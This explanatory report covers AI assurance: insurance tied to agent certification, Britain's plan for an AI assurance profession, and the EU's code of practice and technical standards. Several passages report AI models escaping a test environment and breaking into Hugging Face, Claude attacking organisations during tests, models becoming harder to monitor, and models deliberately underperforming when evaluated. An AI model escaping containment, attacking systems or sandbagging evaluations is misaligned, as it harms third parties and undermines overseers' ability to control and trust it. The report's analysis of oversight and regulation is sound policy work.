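Too many companies also have more than one role in the arrangement. Fieldguide (2026), for example, announced in May that its agents had earned the certificate and that auditors could use its software for AIUC-1 audits. KPMG received its certificate and joined the consortium that advises on the standard at the same time. Such overlaps are common in a young market with few experts. The AICPA could reduce the danger by taking over the accreditation of auditors, or by having someone other than AIUC repeat a sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat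 did with pollution readings.

### Why ordinary insurers are pulling back

Demand for separate AI insurance depends partly on what ordinary policies exclude. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude harm from AI, according to a news report that CSIS cites. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might leave a company without cover simply because someone suing it had mentioned AI. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

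The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as covered, 9 as partly covered and 90 as excluded. The number of exclusions exaggerates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. For instance, product liability insurance may cover an injury caused by faulty AI, and cyber insurance may cover a leak of private data. Still, some AI risks had no cover under any policy.

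Insurers have reason to be cautious. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. CSIS also points to the wide range of losses, from 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. These two losses have little in common, although CSIS attributes them to the same kind of failure, and an insurer could price them separately. The more basic problem is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, which exposes them to adverse selection and to customers who may become less careful once they are insured.

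AIUC-1 is meant to solve this problem by letting the insurer see test results before it sets a price. Other specialists take a similar approach. Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells up to $25 million of cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's market in London. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the AI falls short of it.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. CSIS replies that these insurers lacked both good tools for checking their customers' security and a shared record of incidents. AIUC's tests could supply the tools, but a rival could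 still win customers with an easier test and a lower price.

It is too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses. The first insured ones went live only in February 2026, and neither AIUC nor its partners appear to have published premiums or claims for them. A useful study would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones over several years, using the same definition of an incident. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common classification of incidents and near misses, which would make such a study easier.

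### Can insurance put a price on catastrophe?

Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to measure and don't all happen together. Thousands of customers may use agents built on the same AI model, so one flaw could affect all of them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. Total losses average $10 million a year whether or not the failures are connected, but connected failures make a much larger loss in a single year more likely.

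| | Failures are independent | All companies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| An ordinary year | Usually $4 million to $16 million | Nothing |
| The worst year in a hundred | About $18 million | $1 billion |

An insurer that charged each company somewhat more than $10,000 could cover the independent failures with modest reserves, but it would need a billion dollars to survive the shared failure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This helps explain why specialist policies are capped at about $25 million to $50 million, and why OpenAI could reportedly get no more than $300 million of cover for itself.

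A rare disaster is also hard to price because insurers can learn so little from experience. If a $10 billion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average yearly cost is $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cost is $1 million. Twenty years without a disaster would be 98% likely in the first case and 99.8% likely in the second, so an insurer could hardly use its claims record to tell which case it faced. Hurricane insurers use weather models to help fill such gaps, and AI insurers could run simulations and deliberately attack systems to test them. But AI models gain new abilities with each release, which makes their risks harder to model than those of storms.

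*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and catastrophe models. For the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons or losing control of an AI system, it suggests that frontier developers might form a mutual, a jointly owned insurer, which would give each of them a financial reason to watch the others. They might also use catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, or governments might cover losses above a certain level.

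The US government has shared the risk of nuclear accidents since 1957 and of terrorism since 2002, after private insurers would not cover the largest losses alone. CSIS cautions that nuclear power is a poor model for AI, because inspectors know where each reactor is, while businesses have connected AI to millions of processes. This objection applies more to companies that use AI than to frontier developers, who are few and easy to identify. But if a government covered the developers' largest losses for free, the developers would have less reason to prevent them.

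AIUC-1 addresses only part of this problem, because it certifies agents that companies deploy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI under which it could claim its costs. A certificate for a finished customer service agent would not have covered that test, and Hugging Face was not a buyer who could have asked to see one.

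## Britain's attempt to build a profession of AI assurance

A certificate for a company or an AI agent is only as reliable as the people who did the checking. The British government wants to make this checking a profession, with recognised skills, a code of ethics and perhaps a public register. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads the work. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, cited the Hugging Face break-in when she argued for such a profession in September 2026. She compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, which have qualifications and codes because society learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them.

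### What turns an occupation into a profession

If a bank hires someone to audit the AI system that drafts its replies to complaints, it can't easily judge the audit, because it lacks the expertise it is paying for. Patients have the same problem with doctors, and professions help to solve it.

Members of a profession share specialised knowledge, and exams or supervised work keep out people who lack it. A professional body sets these entry requirements, writes a code of conduct, and can discipline or expel members who break it. Sometimes the law also restricts a professional title to qualified people. Groves and colleagues, following a 1964 account by the sociologist Harold Wilensky, add that an occupation must win the public's confidence in its services.

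The threat of expulsion gives a practitioner a reason to resist a client who wants a more favourable report. But the threat is effective only if somebody checks the practitioner's work, which Gujarat's pollution board hardly did.

### Interviews with fifteen practitioners

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train others to do this work. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance exists to check claims about how AI systems perform and what risks they carry, and that it requires technical knowledge, an understanding of the law, and experience of managing corporate risk.

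Few people have all three in depth, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists. At the bank, a statistician might measure how often the AI's drafts mislead customers, while a lawyer works out which errors would break consumer law. A risk specialist could then judge whether the bank's staff would catch those errors. The team also needs people who can explain their findings to colleagues in other fields.

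The interviewees agreed less about what the work involves. People with a finance background wanted to keep the word "audit" for a check with defined criteria and consequences. Others used it more loosely because clients understood it. The methods also depend on the kind of AI. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

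The interviewees also disagreed about standards. A shared standard makes different auditors' results comparable and protects auditors from the accusation that they invented the test. But it can also limit an audit to what the standard mentions. Several interviewees gave the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A tool that chose applicants at random would do well on this measure, which doesn't account for whether the people chosen can do the job. Some interviewees still thought the law was a useful start because it made audits more normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and discredit everyone who performs it.

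Nearly all of them wanted some form of certification, but many thought their own organisation was best placed to provide it. They generally agreed that a government or a national accreditation body should back any scheme.

Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, such as technical testing or legal evaluation, so that practitioners can add specialisms over time. They want governments to pay for training, and standards bodies to write more specific standards for particular uses of AI. They also advise practitioners to show clients how assurance helps their business, since regulation may not create enough demand. This could lead practitioners to focus on faults that cost a client money over those that hurt other people, and Groves and colleagues say practitioners will have to balance the two. They also want a strong ethical culture, but doubt that good intentions alone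 would withstand commercial pressure.

### The certificates people can already earn

Practitioners have had to assemble their own training. "There's no university course for this", one says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Several organisations now sell courses and exams to fill the gap.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) built its certificate in AI governance on its experience of training data protection officers. The certificate mainly suits people who oversee AI inside a company, and tests their knowledge of how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing qualification. Its exam covers AI governance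 and risk, how to run AI systems, and auditing techniques. BABL AI and ForHumanity run their own programmes to train and certify AI auditors.

The IAPP and ISACA exams are multiple choice. They can show that a candidate knows what a good audit involves, but someone could pass without ever having tried to make a model misbehave. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that it is hard to tell certificates that "just look nice" from those that imply real ability.

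Experienced people may also see no reason to sit an exam. If only newcomers apply, employers could start to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. Something similar but worse happened to TRUSTe's privacy seal, which untrustworthy websites were more likely than others to hold.

### The roadmap of September 2025

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the British government's plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, which together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that the sector's contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. The trade association techUK spoke of sixfold growth over a decade, about a third of the growth DSIT estimated, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

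DSIT found four problems: uneven quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to the information that auditors need, and the speed at which AI changes. It considered three ways to improve quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes in detail:

| Option | What a buyer would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | The practitioner has suitable knowledge, skills or experience | Few courses and exams exist, and the field changes quickly |
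| Certify processes | The firm carries out a particular method, such as a bias audit, properly | It can be slow and expensive, especially for small firms |
| Accredit firms | The firm is competent, impartial and consistent | There are few technical standards to check it against |

DSIT chose to start with the people who provide AI assurance. It thought a regulated industry body with the power to register practitioners against a professional standard might be premature, so it promised to convene a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Professional certification or registration could follow. DSIT was wary of certifying processes partly because the cost and delay of getting cybersecurity products approved had put off many firms. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, certifying processes and accrediting firms remain longer-term goals.

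The plan is weaker on access to information. ICAEW lists what DSIT thought an auditor might need, including a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company oversees and changes it. DSIT suggested transparency standards, guidelines on good practice and technical tools for giving auditors access, none of which would oblige a company to open its records.

DSIT also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new methods, particularly for highly capable AI.

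### What Britain had delivered by the end of 2026

The first money went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards. In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement there. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central part of the Innovation Fund. Under a four-year contract running from April 2026, NPL is to research ways of evaluating AI and help companies develop and check new assurance products (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). If the £10.5 million comes out of the fund's £11 million, about £0.5 million remains for other recipients.

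The government took nine months to launch the consortium, which started on June 8, 2026 for an initial year. Its members include BSI, UKAS, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the consortium must use that year to produce the code of ethics, a process for registering people who accept it, the skills framework, a statement of the information auditors need, and recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says AI auditing will probably be the starting point for a later certificate.

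Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on July 20, six weeks after the launch, and merged DSIT into the business department. He kept Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium, as AI minister and promoted him to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites industry estimates that the reorganisation could cause a six-month delay.

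The consortium survived the change, and in December 2026 techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". But the consortium doesn't appear to have published its code of ethics or skills framework by then, and it has until June 2027 to do so. It is not yet known whether the consortium has made any AI system safer.

### BSI's assessment schemes

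Companies are already selling AI assurance before a profession exists. On October 14, 2026, BSI launched three assessments of AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* compares them.

The one most useful to the bank tests a finished application built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. BSI can measure how often its answers are correct, whether they are consistent with the facts, and whether they contain abuse. It tests the application together with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, because any of these can change the answers. The bank could learn how many of the AI's drafts are wrong, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show. But the measures Biometric Update lists don't include whether a model deceives the people overseeing it.

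Another scheme assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. Companies that pass get a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust. This certificate is narrower and more informative than one for the management of a whole organisation, though it still concerns procedures more than results.

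BSI is also piloting assessments of biometric systems that European law treats as high-risk, such as those that recognise emotions or identify people at a distance. BSI does not yet have the official designation needed to issue the certificates the law requires, so for now it can only help companies prepare.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Assurance practitioners often arrive after someone else has built the system. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the legal scholar Sharma (2023) proposes an earlier check, in which Congress or the American states would require engineers to hold a licence before they can build AI.

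A licensing body made up of AI engineers would decide which degrees, exams and experience applicants need, define what counts as building AI, and write binding rules. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who had, for example, never checked training data for privacy violations. A professional board could then fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke their licence. People harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice, and a court would consider whether the engineer had met the customary standard of care, which is what competent members of the profession normally do.

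Sharma argues that this would protect engineers from their managers. A manager who wants a faster release can overrule an engineer's doubts, but would find this harder if going ahead would break the profession's rules and expose the company to a lawsuit. Critics object that boards and executives decide what to build. Sharma answers that hospital administrators set budgets, but can't cut them so far that doctors would have to commit malpractice.

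The comparison with hospitals depends on doctors largely agreeing about what malpractice is, but AI engineers don't yet agree on how much testing a frontier model needs. A customary standard would protect an engineer who did the same as everyone else, even if everyone tested too little. Sharma accepts that early standards would be crude, but thinks a ban on the worst practices would still help, since some people build models without knowing basic statistics. This is a good argument for licensing people who build hiring or medical tools. It is weaker for frontier developers, whose engineers usually know statistics and whose hardest safety questions have no accepted answer.

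### Safety engineers and AI safety researchers

Aviation and nuclear power already hold people accountable for safety-critical decisions. Much of their practice comes from systems safety engineering, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it. For example, a delivery robot whose brakes and sensors each pass their tests may still hit someone when heavy rain coincides with a rushed operator and an ambiguous instruction. Engineers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use, and independent experts challenge it.

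A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and worries about existential risk complains that systems safety and AI safety hardly work together. Safety engineers routinely ask how a machine would fail if it followed an instruction in the narrowest and most inconvenient way, a failure that AI safety researchers also study and call specification gaming. In the engineer's view, many safety engineers underestimate how new the problems of advanced AI are, or don't take them seriously. AI safety researchers are right that older methods don't transfer unchanged, the engineer says, but some of them then dismiss the whole discipline.

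This is one person's experience, and the separation isn't complete. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began publishing templates for AI safety cases in 2024. The consortium's plans do partly support the complaint. BCS names cybersecurity, data science and internal audit as neighbouring fields whose skills frameworks the consortium should consider, and ICAEW's summary of the roadmap adds software development, but neither mentions safety engineering.

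Safety engineers could probably help most with AI built for a limited purpose. A bank, for example, can describe what its complaints system is for, who uses it and what should happen when it fails. The developer of the underlying model can't list everything people will do with it, so a convincing safety case for the model is much harder to write.

### Who would gain from a profession?

Entry requirements might have kept out some of the people who did most to improve security and drug trials, such as L0pht's hackers and the AIDS activist Mark Harrington. BCS nevertheless wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status. The Engineering Council reports that in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. This shows public support for registration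 but doesn't settle how strict the entry requirements should be.

Demanding rules can also favour large firms. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said the European Union's Digital Services Act set such burdensome audit requirements that most of the work went to the Big Four. Separate certificates for beginners and experienced practitioners would make it easier to enter the field. A government could also limit registration to people who sign formal assurance reports, leaving everyone else free to test AI and publish what they find. Britain's planned code is voluntary, so it would not stop anyone from working.

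Another danger is that a profession would teach methods that are already out of date. In Britain, toxicologists on the professional register must renew their registration every five years, but a five-year-old exam in AI would be nearly useless. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that effective certification schemes update their measures and leave room for new schemes. Ethical duties go out of date more slowly than techniques. A practitioner can promise to disclose who is paying, or to report a failed test, before anyone agrees on how to measure deception. The consortium therefore has good reason to start with a code of ethics, although a buyer could learn little about a practitioner's skill from the code alone.

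The suspicion that a profession will serve its own interests is harder to answer. BCS notes in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". It now leads the consortium, and would probably gain members if registration became compulsory. BSI, another member of the consortium, sells AI assessments. Defenders can reply that people who know the work have to help write its rules, and that the consortium also includes two independent experts and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with the public interest. But the Ada Lovelace Institute had already argued for professionalisation, so it isn't a sceptical outsider.

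Someone expelled from a voluntary register could keep working. Expulsion would harm them only if banks, insurers or public bodies insisted on registered practitioners, and whoever ran the register would then decide who could earn a living in the field. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested that regulators should punish misconduct. A professional body could then teach and examine its members, while an authority that doesn't depend on their fees decides whom to expel.

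## Europe's code of practice and technical standards

The European Union's code for AI developers is voluntary, like Britain's planned code of ethics, but a company that refuses it must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the code, and find another way to show that it does. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, states developers' duties in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to people outside government.

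Independent experts finished writing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as one that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. The committee published its first standard a year after the Code, and the EU has postponed the duties for these systems.

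### Choosing the experts

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could cause large-scale harm), protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It gives little detail on how much testing is enough.

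In July 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, invited outsiders to help draft the code of practice. In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the office asked for unpaid chairs who had relevant expertise, could give time every week, and had no financial interest that might affect their independence. The EU had learned from its 2018 code on disinformation, whose first version many auditors saw as a promise to do the minimum. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission later pushed the companies to accept an independent academic as chair.

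The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who presented a later draft of the code (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, was a vice-chair. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise. Unlike AIDS activists, who had won seats on committees that other people ran, these researchers wrote the text themselves, though the AI Office had picked them and would judge the result.

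### Nine months of drafting

Developers could take part in drafting the code if they did business in the EU or had real plans to. Campaign groups had to be based in the EU and represent a wider group, while academics could join from anywhere. Participants met online in four working groups. In each of three rounds, they discussed a draft and had two weeks to send written comments, which the chairs used to write the next version. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

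Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops, starting in October 2024. The AI Office held these workshops because the companies would have to follow the code and the AI Act gives them the leading role in drawing it up. It promised to share the minutes with all participants. Still, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports concerns, raised near the end of drafting, that several American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the final text.

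That influence is hard to trace from one draft to the next. The European Commission described the second draft as more detailed and better adjusted to the size of each developer, and the third, published in March 2025, as more streamlined. These descriptions don't show who asked for which change. The final text contains provisions that each side had reason to want. Small developers may report in less detail, and companies can remove commercial secrets from what they publish, but they may not retaliate against outside evaluators who publish their findings.

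### What a frontier developer must do

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, maintains a *Safety & Security Chapter* page with the full text.

A developer preparing a new model needs a written framework that divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, and the developer must estimate when it will build a model that reaches the next tier. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require.

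The developer must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. Independent outside evaluators must usually test it too. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives two exceptions: the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

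The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If they aren't acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until better safeguards reduce the risk. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and states what would make that justification fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. For its most capable models, the developer normally has to update the report every six months.

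After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't sue them for testing in good faith, and it can normally delay their findings for no more than 30 business days. Software vendors conceded much the same bargain to hackers, though only after years of public fights. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm:

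| If the model was involved in | The developer must report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

AI safety researchers' ideas appear throughout the chapter. Its definition of deception, for example, covers a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately does badly. A frontier developer that has signed the code must now consider this possibility before a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice.

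The code's main weakness is that each developer sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the code even if one released a much more dangerous model than the other. The developer also chooses its outside evaluators. The code requires them to have no financial dependence on the developer, which, read strictly, would exclude a firm that relies on that developer's fees for its income. But the developer only has to explain its choice to the AI Office, whereas in Gujarat, researchers assigned the auditors.

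### Who signed, and why

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the code and has continued to oppose it publicly. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

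A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. It can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way, which may take more time and effort. xAI has to do this for the transparency and copyright rules. The voluntary code therefore works a little like SOC 2 reports in purchasing.

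### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not punish anyone for the first year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's approach during that year as "very cooperative". On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

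The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said in an interview that about ten companies had received questions about safety and about twenty about copyright and training data, and that the AI Office had also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate models (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers (Mondaq, 2026, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

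Two companies that had signed the code, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already under scrutiny for attacks by their models. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

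The case could test how far the Act applies to research inside a laboratory. According to the AI Office's 2024 call, the rules don't cover a model used only for research and development before its release. But both companies signed the code's safety chapter, under which developers are to manage systemic risk throughout development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The incidents show that signing the code wasn't enough to keep models contained, but they don't prove that the code is useless, since nobody knows how many other incidents it prevented.

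Critics wanted the AI Office to act sooner. A trade association for small technology companies complained that Europe had answered the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An American backlash is one reason for caution. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

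The AI Office also lacks people. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to enlarge its safety unit to 100. They also wanted it to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts well above usual government rates and recruits them in California. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps the office. The office has also launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, which the chairs had also requested.

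In November, several nonprofits and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. Gujarat's re-checks were designed to fix this weakness. The AI Office now has the legal power to repeat a developer's tests, but by early December it did not appear to have published any such check and had not fined anyone.

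### How a technical standard gets the force of law

The AI Act treats AI much as older EU laws treat toys or lifts. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* calls the Act a product-safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request to fit a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's official journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity.

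Suppose a vendor sells a bank a system for deciding who gets a loan. The Act requires the vendor to have a quality management system. Without a standard, the vendor has to persuade the authorities that its own arrangements are good enough. If it follows a cited standard, the authorities have to show what is wrong with the vendor's arrangements. The code of practice offers weaker protection, because it gives developers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but no presumption that they comply.

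CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality management for high-risk systems. CEPA, a Washington think tank, explains that the standard will bring the presumption of conformity only when the Commission formally recognises it. CEPA expects many companies to want both this standard and ISO/IEC 42001, which buyers around the world know but which doesn't address the Act's specific duties. A large company can afford the duplication, but a small vendor may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

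### Who can afford to take part

The members of the CEN and CENELEC committee are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or Britain's BSI, and the experts who write the standards usually join through one of them. Many of these experts work for companies or consultancies that pay for their time. European consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions, but only the national bodies vote.

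For a small charity, the greatest cost is probably staff time. Suppose following either process takes one person a day a week, and each day costs €300. Following the code for its planned nine months would cost about €12,000. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, so following the committee until its first standard appeared would have taken just over three years and cost about €50,000. The charity would then have to continue, because the other standards are unfinished. Some national bodies also charge a fee. A large AI company could easily afford these sums, and could send people to several meetings at once.

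A newcomer must also find out which committee matters. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, mentions a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI. It finds that companies themselves are unsure which ones to follow.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, so the first one was about 15 months late. The committee had started before the EU agreed on the Act's final text, and it couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. National delegations also have to broadly agree, which takes longer when the subject is new and the result will have legal weight.

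The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready. The EU eventually set fixed dates, and the duties will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

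Companies fairly complained about having to meet requirements before anyone had written down how. But the delay means that people wrongly refused a loan by an AI system will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Tying the law's start date to the standards would also have given some of the people writing them a reason to work slowly, because their employers would rather not face the duties at all. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the fixed dates remove most of the incentive to do so. The AI Act handled this problem better for general-purpose models, because the Commission could have written the rules itself if the experts had failed to produce an adequate code in time.

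### Comparing the code with the standards

| | Code of Practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 13 unpaid experts appointed by the AI Office | Experts who mostly join through national standards bodies |
| Speed | Finished in July 2025, about three months late | First standard after just over three years |
| Openness | Over 1,000 contributors; free to read | Entry through a national body; finished standards usually cost money |
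| Legal force | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites the standard |
| Companies' main advantage | Separate workshops, and the option not to sign | Staff who can attend for years |

The experts were faster largely because they could settle an argument by choosing the wording themselves. This also let them keep strict requirements that a single unhappy delegation might have delayed on a committee. But their authority depended on the AI Office choosing the right people, and a future AI Office could appoint experts with closer ties to the industry.

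Companies influenced the code of practice and the technical standards differently. A voluntary code would have been worth little if most frontier developers had rejected it, so the chairs had to keep a handful of companies willing to sign. Meta's refusal showed that the danger was real. No single company has that much power on a standards committee, but those that can pay for years of meetings have more say.

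The code was a better opportunity for AI safety researchers, who had expertise and publications but few people to spare for committees. They may still need to join the committees. If European standards bodies later write a suitable standard for general-purpose models, following it will give developers the presumption of conformity and so a reason to prefer it to the code.

### Should a technical committee decide what is fair?

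Engineers can decide how to measure the temperature of a coffee pot's handle without making judgments about justice. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and critics argue that a technical committee should not decide what those rights require.

In an invented example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. 80 applicants in group A would repay, and 60 in group B would. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those 80 people from A and 60 from B. It would treat applicants who would repay the same way in both groups, but B's approval rate would be only 75% of A's. The system would fail a standard that required B's rate to be at least 80% of A's. The bank could approve 70 people from each group instead, but it would then refuse 10 people in A who would have repaid, and lend to 10 in B who would fall into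 debt they couldn't repay.

No measurement can show which of these outcomes is fair, because that depends on why fewer people in group B can repay and how much of that disadvantage the bank should have to make up for. Critics want elected lawmakers or courts to decide such questions, since the applicants can't vote out a standards committee and may never have heard of it. The presumption of conformity makes this more serious, because a rejected applicant who complains would have to challenge a vendor that had followed the official standard.

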